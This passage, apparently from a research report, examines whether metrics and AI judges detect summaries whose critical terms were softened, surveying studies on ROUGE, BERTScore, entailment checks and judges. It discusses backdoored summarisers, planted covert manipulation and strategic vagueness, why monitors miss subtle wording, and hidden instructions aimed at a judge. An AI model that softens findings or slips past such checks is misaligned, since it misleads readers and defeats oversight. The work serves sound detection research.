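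3. The program averages these best matches over the words of the summary and over the words of the reference, then combines the two averages.

BERTScore can give "company" credit as a match for "firm". *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) therefore describes it as more robust than ROUGE when a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

This weakness arises because models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, and words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which lead standard models to place "hot" and "cold" close together. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), later studies found the same problem in transformers, the type of model behind current AI systems. Critical terms also share contexts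 with their milder replacements. For example, both "fatal" and "serious" can describe an accident, an injury or an error.

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, measured how much reversing a judgement lowers a text's score. They made two versions of each of 100 restaurant reviews, changing one word each time. One version reversed the sentiment, for example by replacing "horrible" with "nice", and the other made a harmless change, such as "him" for "us". They scored both versions against the original with BERTScore and two machine translation metrics. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average scores for the two versions differed by at most three points, and BERTScore still averaged 85 when the sentiment was reversed.

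Two translated tweets in the same study had a similar result to the invented example. An acceptable translation, "My love is like clouds, always fill me with joy", scored only 0.52 because the reference began "Sweetie like clouds". A translation that turned "happiness" into "anger" scored 0.89. BERTScore did better on average with real English tweets, where its scores fell as the sentiment errors got worse. But *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) reports an average BERTScore of 0.91 for critical errors in translated Arabic tweets about mental health.

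Some wrong words even raise the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes an automated attack on BERTScore that searched for replacements that made the text worse but barely changed its score. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" in one sentence raised the score by 0.28%.

None of these tests used softened terms. "Serious" is closer in meaning to "fatal" than "nice" is to "horrible", so BERTScore probably penalises that substitution even less.

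Embeddings can register such differences in meaning, but a change in wording can have a larger effect. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) tested nine sentence-embedding setups on 20 sentences each. In all 180 cases, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it faithfully did. But the reversals had kept most of the original words, while the restatements had replaced nearly all of them. When the two kinds of edit had similar word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. An adversary who substitutes a few terms benefits from the same effect, because he leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

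### Weaker claims that the source still supports

Faithfulness metrics should catch substitutions more reliably because they compare the summary with the source, where the critical term is certain to appear. Most check whether the source entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. SummaC, for example, uses a classifier to test whether source sentences entail summary sentences. AlignScore and MiniCheck are newer models trained to assess whether a source supports a claim.

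Researchers developed these metrics mainly to catch claims that a model had made up. If the source reports a serious defect and the summary calls it fatal, the metric should give a low score because the source doesn't support the summary. If the source reports a fatal defect and the summary calls it serious, the summary passes, because any fatal defect is also serious and the source therefore entails the summary. A classifier that accepts this weaker summary is correct, since its task is only to find unsupported additions.

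Not every substitution passes this test:

| Source | Summary | Does the source entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| a fatal defect | a serious defect | yes |
| tests proved contamination | tests suggested contamination | yes, on an ordinary reading |
| misled inspectors | engaged inspectors | arguably |
| concealed a defect | managed a defect | not clearly |
| paid bribes | paid commissions | no |

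A firm can conceal a defect without managing it, so an accurate metric should reject the whole altered sentence, since one unsupported part is enough to break the entailment. But a careful adversary could write "did not disclose", which would pass because it follows from "concealed", even though it omits the intent. Checking the opposite direction too would catch "serious", because a serious defect need not be fatal, but most entailment metrics check only one direction.

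Long documents create another gap. Many metrics can't process a whole inquiry report at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a common solution:

1. For each sentence in the summary, a program finds the most similar sentences in the source.
2. It adds the neighbouring sentences to each of them to form short passages.
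3. The metric scores the summary sentence against every passage, and the program keeps the highest score.
4. The program averages these scores over the whole summary.

Keeping the highest score makes sense when one passage is enough to support a claim. But inquiry reports often quote the people they criticise. If a report quotes the firm's statement that it "managed" the defect, that quote alone could give the altered sentence a high score, even if the rest of the report contradicts it.

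### Tests with one planted error

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) is an early test for small changes. Annotators made 889 pairs of original and altered summaries by editing summaries of news articles, introducing a single error each time with as few changes as possible. For 693 pairs, they had to introduce a particular type of error, such as a wrong verb, person or date. For the other 196, they were free to choose the error.

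For each of 12 metrics, the researchers counted how often the altered summary scored lower than its original. They also computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one (50% by chance). The table shows results for six of the metrics on the 693 pairs. Here ROUGE-2 and BERTScore compare the summary with the article, because the original summary was also being tested.

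| Metric | How it works | Altered summary scored lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | probability of the summary, given the article | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| QAFactEval | questions and answers | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| BERTScore | embeddings | 81.4% | 55.0% |
| SummaC | entailment | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| ROUGE-2 | word pairs | 67.2% | 53.2% |
| FactCC | entailment | 59.5% | 57.2% |

The gap between the last two columns matters most for term substitution. BARTScore nearly always scores the original higher than its altered version, but scores vary so much between summaries that it is hard to tell much from one score alone. An evaluator who suspects that a summary has been softened normally has only that summary, so the AUC is the better guide to their chances of detecting the change.

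Most metrics also missed errors more often when the errors used material from elsewhere in the article than when they introduced new material. ROUGE-2 gave the altered summary a lower score for 57.1% of errors of the first kind and 77.7% of the second, and BERTScore did so for 77.3% and 85.9%. This suggests that an adversary who substitutes a milder word is less likely to be detected if the source uses that word elsewhere.

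*BUMP* has no category for softening, but one of its examples is similar. An article reported that the footballer Jordan Henderson had signed a new contract and urged a teammate to do the same. One annotator changed "urged" to "discouraged" in the summary, and all 12 metrics gave the edited version a lower score. Another changed "has signed" to "is considering signing", which makes the event less certain, and only eight metrics lowered the score. The article doesn't entail this weaker version, so the entailment metrics had a better chance of catching the change than they would if "serious" replaced "fatal".

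### Harmless edits and empty phrases

A metric is of little use for catching errors if harmless rewording changes its score as much as an error does. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics for this. They took summaries that people had marked as wrong, along with versions corrected by small edits. They also had GPT-4 reword the summaries without changing the facts. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the original and the reworded version about the same.

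Several metrics did not reliably improve after corrections or stay stable after rewording. Scores from QuestEval, which uses questions and answers, and from one version of SummaC showed no meaningful improvement after the corrections. SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore reacted too strongly to rewording, and in some metrics a superficial change moved the score more than a real correction did. The most reliable of the six was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini prompted to rate the summary.

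The researchers also tried to raise scores by adding phrases that carry no information. Adding "the document discusses" or a sentence claiming that the summary matched the document raised scores on most specialised metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as fixing an error. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore's rating of a claim about a games console rose from 0.33 to 0.76. An adversary could use such a phrase to offset a lower score for "managed", although the extra words might attract attention.

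Mujahid and colleagues extended the rewording test to long science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. They planted no errors, so they measured only how stable scores are when a claim's wording changes but its meaning does not. AlignScore fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries. MiniCheck changed little overall but had difficulty with negations that kept the meaning. No human checked whether all of GPT-4o's edits were harmless.

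Scores also depended heavily on passage length. AlignScore gave the unedited legal summaries an average of 0.36 when each passage was a single sentence, and 0.64 when the passage included two more sentences on either side. Differences this large make it hard to choose a threshold below which a summary counts as suspicious.

### Hedged claims

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that comes closer to softening. A model rewrote claims as noncommittal statements, so that "the method is effective" became "the method may have some merit". The researchers used this test on peer reviews and answers to questions, but not on their two collections of summaries.

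They also proposed a new metric. A language model splits the reference into single claims, and another prompt asks whether the text under test supports each one. The metric then subtracts the result for unrelated references, so that generic text earns nothing:

score = share of claims supported in the matching reference − share supported in unrelated references

This metric could in principle catch softening, because it checks whether the text supports the reference, and "a serious defect" doesn't support the claim that the defect was fatal.

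The table shows how changes in one collection of peer-grading reviews affected three metrics. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores normally vary.

| Change to the review | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | New metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | +0.28 | −0.06 | −0.84 |
| Claims hedged | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Only rephrased | +0.47 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-L went up even when the verdict was reversed, and BERTScore showed no clear change in any of the three cases. The new metric clearly penalised a reversed verdict, but its score barely changed when claims were hedged. In the five collections where the researchers ran this test, the score for hedged claims fell by at most 0.19.

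Xu and colleagues nevertheless report no failures of the new metric in 30 tests, because they count a failure only when a manipulation significantly raises the score. That suits their purpose of finding metrics that nobody can exploit for a better rating. But a metric meant to detect softening also fails if softening leaves the score unchanged.

In two other collections of reviews, hedging lowered ROUGE-L by 1.42 and 1.20 standard deviations, but ordinary rephrasing lowered it by 1.97 and 0.98, so the drops don't show that ROUGE-L detected hedging. The score depended mainly on how many words changed, and term substitution changes very few.

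No test described here changed a summary only by softening its critical terms. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend benchmarks that could fill this gap, with several versions of each summary containing errors of different severity. For the invented example, the versions might use "fatal", "serious" and "minor", and a useful metric would have to rank them in that order.

### One word in an average

Even if a metric recognises that a term is too mild, averaging can hide the result. In the eleven-word example, three substitutions lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.27. Suppose instead that a summary and its reference have 200 words each, and that someone replaces one matching word. The scores change roughly as follows:

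- ROUGE-1 falls by 1/200, or 0.005.
- ROUGE-2 falls by at most 2/199, or about 0.01, because the word belongs to two pairs.
- BERTScore falls by 0.001 if the similarity of the word's best match drops from 1 to 0.8.
- A faithfulness metric that averages ten sentences falls by 0.05 if the score of the affected sentence drops from 0.9 to 0.4. It doesn't fall at all if the metric considers the milder claim supported.

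Differences of this size are too small to stand out from the normal variation in scores among good summaries. They shrink further when a developer averages over a test set. If a model softens only its summaries of reports about one company, and these reports make up 1% of the test documents, a loss of 0.005 per affected summary lowers the overall average by 0.00005. This makes the nearly normal ROUGE scores of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered models less reassuring.

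Embeddings of whole sentences have a similar problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one saying that funds "may be available" and the other that they "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one version raised it to 0.98.

Averaging can also offset a known error. When Ramprasad and Wallace added an unrelated sentence from the source to a faulty summary, its score rose on most metrics, in many cases by at least as much as it did after a correction. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average can avoid some of this, but low scores are common in faithful summaries too. In the long-document tests, MiniCheck gave expert-written summaries of science fiction stories an average of only 0.11 to 0.19, so one low sentence score would hardly stand out.

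### What the scores can still do

These scores are mainly for comparing systems over many texts, where human ratings would be too slow and expensive, and were never meant to judge a single word. *BERTScore* tested its metric on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it agreed well with human judgements. For summaries the agreement is weaker. On one standard collection, Xu and colleagues found a correlation with human ratings of 0.25 for BERTScore and 0.11 for ROUGE-L, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

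The scores are better at detecting gross failures. When the same researchers replaced an answer with the answer to a different question, ROUGE-L fell by 1.18 standard deviations and BERTScore by 1.89. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), overlap scores such as ROUGE fell steadily as the researchers added unrelated sentences to a summary, while metrics often recommended as more sensitive to content were less reliable. A sudden drop in ROUGE after a model update is therefore worth investigating.

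Faithfulness metrics are useful for detecting additions. In *BUMP*, names and other details that didn't appear in the article were generally the easiest errors to find, and BARTScore gave the altered summary a lower score in 97.4% of those pairs. Such a metric is much more likely to catch an adversary who adds praise or invents a fact than one who only replaces "fatal" with "serious".

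## Can another language model act as the judge?

An AI judge could catch substitutions that word counts miss, because a language model can recognise that "managed" conveys less than "concealed". In Ramprasad and Wallace's comparison of six metrics, a prompted language model was the most reliable. But a judge's verdict depends heavily on the instructions and texts it receives.

### How to set up a judge

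An evaluator can turn an ordinary language model into a judge without training it. The prompt needs three parts:

1. The material. This is the summary under assessment, sometimes with its source, a reference summary or a competing summary.
2. The question, often with definitions and a description of what each score means.
3. The form of the answer, such as yes or no, a score from 1 to 5 or a ranking. Many prompts also ask for an explanation.

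A program then sends this prompt to the model for each summary and collects the verdicts. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the model Qwen-3-32B grades summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including factual alignment and political neutrality. The study leaves a check by human experts to future work.

An auditor can ask the judge about a specific type of manipulation, as in "Does this summary describe misconduct in milder words than the source?", or ask whether anything is wrong with the summary. The open question suits an auditor who doesn't know what an adversary has done, but it leaves the judge to determine what counts as manipulation. The judge can then easily miss an ordinary verb substituted into a fluent sentence.

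### Ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues compared both kinds of question. They define ten categories of "hidden intention", their term for covert influence in a model's answers: strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive refusal, invented consensus, unsafe code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, reinforcement of the user's beliefs, emotional manipulation, and disinformation.

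The researchers planted the behaviour themselves so they would know which answers were manipulated. ChatGPT wrote 4,000 prompts, 400 for each category, and two small models answered them. Prompt templates switched the behaviour on for a chosen topic in about half of the cases. In the vagueness category, for instance, questions about AI got evasive answers and other questions got normal ones. A second version of each category used a different topic, such as exercise instead of AI. Three people checked a tenth of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the planted label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

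The team first tried text classifiers that work on embeddings. These were very accurate on the topic they were trained on, but when the same behaviour appeared on the other topic, their F1 score fell below 0.15 for several categories. F1 combines precision with the share of manipulated texts the classifier catches, and a perfect score is 1. The classifiers had evidently learned to recognise the topic more than the manipulation, so a classifier trained on softened reports about one company might fail on reports about another.

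AI judges did better. The table shows the share of manipulated answers each judge missed and then the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged, averaged over the ten categories.

| Judge | Prompt names the category | Prompt lists all ten | Prompt names none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |
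| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | not tested | 2% / 66% |

When no category was named, o3 missed more than half of the manipulated answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. Some of those flags may be justified, because each answer was labelled for only one category and could contain another kind of manipulation.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, missed more than GPT-4.1 in all three settings. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, such as o3, had no consistent advantage either. Qwen QwQ-32B's reasoning often included arguments that a manipulative answer was harmless.

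### The categories closest to softening

None of the ten categories is term substitution. The judges assessed answers to questions, and there was no source document whose words an answer could have weakened. Strategic vagueness comes closest, because it makes claims sound less certain. One planted answer says that exercise "may potentially" help to maintain healthy blood pressure. The judges missed far more of these answers than the averages suggest:

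| Judge | Prompt names vagueness | Prompt lists all ten | Prompt names none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 41% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 97% | 99.5% |
| o3 | 51% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | not tested | 12% |

The prompt in the last column did tell judges to look for vague, ambiguous or overly cautious phrasing, but most of them probably took hedging for ordinary caution. Claude Opus 4 is the exception, but without the name it also flagged 29% of the normal answers in this category, up from 0.5% with it. People also found vagueness hard to judge. The three annotators agreed only moderately, although their majority verdict was right in all 40 cases they checked.

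Political and commercial manipulation also overlap with softening, because both can involve kinder words for one side. The planted examples were much cruder, with models promoting extremist views on immigration or recommending Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars. GPT-4.1 missed 2% of the political examples when it was told the category. For commercial manipulation, naming the category raised its misses from 4% to 32%, though its wrong flags fell from 32% to 13%. A definition can evidently make a judge too strict about what counts as manipulation.

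### Why rare manipulation produces false alarms

About half of the answers in this test were manipulated. In real use, most summaries are probably not, and then wrong flags can easily outnumber correct ones. Prevalence is the share of all summaries that someone has manipulated, and precision is the share of flagged summaries that are in fact manipulated. Srivastav and colleagues calculate precision with Bayes' rule:

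precision = (catch rate × prevalence) ÷ [catch rate × prevalence + false-flag rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 1% of 10,000 summaries are manipulated, and a judge catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- It flags 88 of the 100 manipulated summaries.
- It flags 990 of the 9,900 honest ones.
- It raises 1,078 flags in total, so its precision is 88/1,078, or about 8%.

If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest summaries, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and its precision would be about 90%. Both false-flag rates are assumptions. The 10% is GPT-4.1's average in the test above, with the category named, and nobody has measured the rate for softened summaries. The 0.1% is a made-up figure, used to show how rare false alarms would have to be.

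With the original rates, the same judge would also reach 90% precision if half of the summaries were manipulated, so a balanced test can make a judge look much more reliable than it would be in use. An auditor could raise precision by examining only summaries that somebody has a motive to soften, such as those about one company's accidents, where manipulation may be more common.

Newer models have the same difficulty in a related task, finding false references in scientific papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on 2,526 real and false references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false ones but also flagged 15.4% of the real ones. If 2% of references were false, about 11% of those it flagged would be false. Letting GPT-5.1 consult databases raised the share of false references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of real ones it flagged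 from 41% to 48%.

The best results came from using a rule-based program to settle the clear cases and a language model to judge only the uncertain ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the combination caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. If 2% of references were false, only about 35% of its flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues treat the measured performance as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. They conclude that a person has to review every flag.

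Even an imprecise judge can help to estimate how common manipulation is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends correcting an AI judge's count for its known errors, using a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the invented example, this gives (0.1078 − 0.10) ÷ (0.88 − 0.10) = 0.01, which is the correct 1%. But the estimate depends on accurate error rates. Assuming a false-flag rate of 9.5% instead of 10% would give 1.6%, and assuming 10.5% would give 0.4%. The method also doesn't identify which summaries are manipulated.

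### Biases in judging summaries

Developers often have a judge choose the better of two summaries. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine small models as judges, with about 1 to 12 billion weights, on summaries of 562 articles. They gave each judge the article, a human summary and a model's summary of similar length. They ran every comparison in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same.

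The judges rarely chose the human summary. Eight of the nine favoured machine summaries more strongly as the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases, a pattern called overlap bias. This could help an adversary if a developer tests a summariser against human summaries, because a judge might prefer a fluent machine summary with "managed" to a differently worded human one with "concealed".

When the two summaries were very similar, the judges' choices depended more on the order in which the summaries appeared. The larger models tended to choose the summary they saw last, and the smaller ones the first. An honest summary and its softened version differ in only a few words, so a judge comparing them might have the same problem. The experiment can't confirm this, because Fang and colleagues did not plant errors, and a tie may be the right answer for two equally good summaries.

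Much larger judges from 2026 did not show the same preference for machine summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two other models judged 11,499 sets of six summaries, one written by a person and five by the models. Each judge was given the source and the six summaries, in random order and without authors' names. It scored informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, then ranked the six. The main results exclude each model's judgments of its own summaries.

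The human summary beat the models' summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons. The judges agreed with the human majority on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs, depending on the judge and the quality being scored. These results suggest that overlap bias is a weakness of small judges or of simple prompts, though the two studies also used different documents. The results don't show that large judges notice a softened word, because the summaries came from different writers and differed in much more than one term.

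Judges also tend to prefer paraphrase to copying. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), four small models compared language models' summaries with extractive ones. Three chose the language model's summary every time, and the fourth nearly always did. The study attributes this to better quality, which is plausible, since copied sentences often fit together badly. But these judges would evidently give an extractive summary little credit for keeping the word "concealed".

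Labels can influence a verdict too. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as recent or written by an expert, and that their explanations rarely mentioned the label. Two models that did mention the date still changed their verdicts at rates of 37% and 32%. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that a file's name can also bias an assessment. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge based its verdict on a summary's wording.

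Current models can also be sensitive to the set-up. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompt designs, rating scales and models. GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's ranged from 83.5% to 99.6%. An evaluator would have to test the exact combination of model and prompt that will judge the summaries.

### The same rule in two languages

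Checking translated summaries also requires a judge that applies a rule the same way in each language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study that combined projects by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, tested this with three guardrails, which are programs that check a model's input or output against a written policy. All three used language models.

In the study, three models answered 30 questions about asylum, posed in English and in Farsi. Each guardrail then assessed every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi. Ideally, the two verdicts would always match.

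When the language of the policy changed, the guardrail Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, gave scores at least two points apart in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. FlowJudge's scores differed that much in at most 3.3% of cases, but it gave most answers high scores, so its consistency may only reflect leniency. The third guardrail, based on GPT-5-nano, gave yes-or-no verdicts, and 10% to 21% of them changed with the policy's language.

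Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so random variation may account for part of the difference. Their explanations were also unreliable. Glider's explanation for one answer cited terms that did not occur in it, and FlowJudge's output included an objection to medical advice that an answer had not given. None of the texts were summaries, but a judge of softened wording could have the same problems. A false-flag rate measured in English also may not apply to Farsi.

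### What changes when the judge has the source

The pessimistic results on hidden intentions may not apply to summaries, because those judges saw only a question and an answer, whereas a judge of summaries can also have the source. The judge can then find the report's wording for the defect and compare it with the summary's, which is easier than detecting covert influence in general.

*ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language medical summaries, supports this. GPT-5.2 checked individual claims against the abstract of the original paper and agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims. When it judged whether a summary reinforced biased framing of protected groups, it agreed with the human majority in only 60% of cases. The second question was also harder for people, with agreement between pairs of annotators ranging from 40% to 100%.

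Small judges can also react to a single wrong word when they have the article. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) planted eight types of error in news summaries, including misspellings, wrong numbers, wrong names and antonyms, and traced how two judges scored each summary from 1 to 5. The judges' early layers registered the altered word, and their middle layers passed on the results of comparing it with other text, including the article. The score formed late, around layer 25 or 26 of 32. Antonyms and wrong names got the lowest scores, 2 from one judge and 1 from the other.

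This shows that such a comparison can succeed, but not how often, because Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error changed the score. Also, none of their errors replaced a word with a milder one. Unlike "disclosed", "managed" is not an antonym of "concealed", so a judge might accept it as a paraphrase even though it is not a synonym.

The wording of the question still matters when the judge has the source. If the source calls a defect "fatal" and the summary calls it "serious", a judge asked only whether the source supports the summary should say yes, as an entailment metric would. The question has to be whether the summary is weaker than the source. Giving the judge the source also creates a new risk, because a document with hidden instructions for the summariser can also contain instructions for the judge.

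## Which checks reveal changed terms in a single summary?

Anyone with both the source and the summary can find a substituted term by comparing the words the two texts use for the same fact. They do not need access to the model or any idea of who might have interfered. Comparing by hand is slow, and published tests of automated methods mostly cover factual errors, so they give only indirect evidence of how well those methods would detect softened wording.

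### The procedure by hand

1. List the critical terms in the source. For each one, note the statement that contains it and who makes that statement. Do this before reading the summary, because its wording could influence the list.
2. Find the statement in the summary that reports the same fact. Names, dates and numbers are the best guides, since an adversary leaves them unchanged.
3. Write down the word that the summary uses.
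4. Mark the term as kept, weakened, reversed or missing.

It matters who uses a term in the source. For example, an inquiry report may find that a firm "concealed" a defect but quote the firm as saying that it "managed" the defect. A summary that presents "managed" as the inquiry's own finding has weakened the finding, even though the word occurs in the source.

The table shows the procedure applied to the altered sentence from the invented example and to the faithful paraphrase, "For years the company hid a deadly flaw and deceived inspectors."

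| Term in the source | Paraphrase | Mark | Altered summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concealed | hid | kept | managed | weakened |
| fatal | deadly | kept | serious | weakened |
| misled | deceived | kept | engaged | weakened |

The paraphrase passes this check and the altered sentence fails, whereas ROUGE ranked the altered sentence higher. If a summary said only "The firm concealed a fatal defect", the check would label "misled" as "missing". If it said "The firm reported the defect to inspectors", the check would label "concealed" as "reversed".

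The hardest decision is whether a summary has kept a word's meaning or weakened it. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) contains a useful rule for people who compare scientific claims with rewritten versions. They consider whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. A defect that injured people without killing anyone would support "serious" but not "fatal", so "serious" is weaker. The rule is too strict for numbers in a summary, because it rejects "approximately 20% better" as a version of "20% better". It helps less with moral judgements, since people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the treatment of detainees was cruel or strict.

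Separate marks are more informative than an overall score. *LongNovel* (2026) tests summaries of novels, and its instructions for an automatic checker list a replaced verb, such as "quarreled" for "talked", as an error. But they allow 4 out of 5 points for a summary with slight shifts in meaning, and they require the checker to name error types only for scores below 3. A softened summary could therefore get a good score without the checker naming the type of error.

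Any honest summary will omit many critical terms. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, used 400 news articles in which annotators had labelled words for events that carry a moral judgement, about 24 per article. Ordinary summaries of 60 of these articles, limited to 200 words, kept five or six of the labelled words on average. A missing term is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, but a milder replacement at least shows that the summary kept the fact and softened the wording.

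### Dictionaries of word strength

A dictionary check scores each word for sentiment, severity or connotation (the attitude a word suggests beyond its literal meaning). It looks up the source's term and the summary's term and flags a drop in score. For example, if the source says "fatal", with a severity of 1.0, and the summary says "serious", with 0.6, the drop is 0.4.

A language model can write such a dictionary. For *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026), GPT-5 scored the intensity of about 100 words from online discussions of Brexit. The prompt fixed ten scores in advance, from 0.3 for "somewhat" to 1.0 for "completely", and the researchers ran it five times to avoid relying on a single list. A dictionary for accident reports would need its own fixed scores, and people would have to check the order in which it ranks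 words. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) sorts ten words, from "slightly" to "dramatically", into six levels of intensity, but its author warns that no survey has confirmed the levels yet.

This method's main weakness is that it ignores context. "Fatal" is severe in an accident report but routine in the phrase "fatal error" in a software manual. A simple lookup also treats "no fatal defects" like "fatal defects", and a list of single words doesn't contain phrases such as "did not disclose".

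General sentiment dictionaries are easier to get. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) used one, VADER, to compare the tone of model summaries of texts that differed only in the demographic details of the person described. Like other scores for whole texts, a VADER score may hardly change when a summary softens one verb.

Honest summaries also tend to sound more neutral than their sources. In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) measured how widely sentiment scores vary within a text. They tested two small models trained on human preferences, using posts and news articles in eight languages. In English, the spread fell from 0.72 in the sources to 0.54 in the summaries. The exact values are uncertain because another comparison in the same study gives 0.121 for this kind of training, with no explanation for the difference in scale. But the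 decrease suggests that a dictionary check that flags every drop in tone would flag many honest summaries.

Liscio and colleagues' experiment is the closest published test of whether loaded words survive. They gave three models several prompts and counted how many of the labelled words each summary kept. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

| Prompt | Labelled words kept | QAFactEval | SummaC |
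|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for a summary | 5.85 | 3.76 | 0.39 |
| With a list of words from a trained classifier | 8.75 | 3.70 | 0.37 |
| With the annotators' list of words | 10.02 | 3.72 | 0.37 |

The annotators' list increased the number of words kept by 71%, while scores on both faithfulness metrics fell slightly. This supports the view that such metrics are barely sensitive to whether loaded words are kept. However, when eight media experts rated how well the summaries preserved the article's moral framing on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the ordinary summaries 2.83 and the classifier-based ones 3.96.

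The count includes other forms of the same word, such as "conceals", but counts a synonym such as "hid" as a loss. It also didn't correlate significantly with the ratings of people recruited online, so Liscio and colleagues conclude that preserving a moral framing requires human judgement. They didn't plant milder words, and the count doesn't distinguish labelled words that the summary left out from those it softened.

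Their results also show that listing the critical terms is hard to automate. When asked to find the labelled words, the three large models reached F1 scores of only 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model that the team had trained on human labels. Newer models may do better, but any term that a program leaves off the list goes unchecked.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment check in one direction accepts "serious" for "fatal". With a check in both directions, every pair of matching statements gives one of four results:

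| Source entails summary | Summary entails source | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | same strength | "deadly" for "fatal" |
| yes | no | weaker or less detailed | "serious" for "fatal" |
| no | yes | stronger or more detailed | "fatal" for "serious" |
| no | no | a different claim | "managed" for "concealed" |

The program has to compare short statements, such as "The defect was fatal" and "The defect was serious". A whole summary rarely entails its source because it leaves out most of the details.

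*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) explains why mathematical statements must be checked for entailment in both directions: checking only one misses either stronger or weaker versions. *ITPEval* (2026) applied this check to theorems translated from one proof program's language to another's. Of 322 translations, 174 were equivalent to the reference version, 16 were only weaker, none was only stronger, and in 132 neither version entailed the other. A checker who flagged only one-way entailment would have missed most of the translations that differed from the reference, even though entailment is exact in mathematics. A checker of summaries should also flag the last row of the table, or "managed" will go undetected.

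In ordinary language, differences in length cause false alarms. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France, in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, although both answers in each pair state the same fact.

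Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that reads the question along with each answer. It detected unreliable answers with an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier method. But its training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. If both "fatal" and "serious" counted as correct, it would learn to ignore the difference between them, which a check for changed terms needs to detect. The researchers tested it on right and wrong answers, not on answers with softened wording.

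Entailment models also confuse accusations with facts, according to *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), and can mistake shared wording for shared meaning. Suppose an inquiry finds that a firm concealed a defect, but the summary reads "Critics accused the firm of concealing a defect." The summary makes the finding seem much less certain, but a model with both weaknesses might label the two statements equivalent.

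When sources were long, the entailment model in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) missed summaries with a single altered fact because the relevant passage was beyond the model's input limit. Checking each summary sentence against short sections of the source worked best of the methods tested, but needed about twenty times as many model runs.

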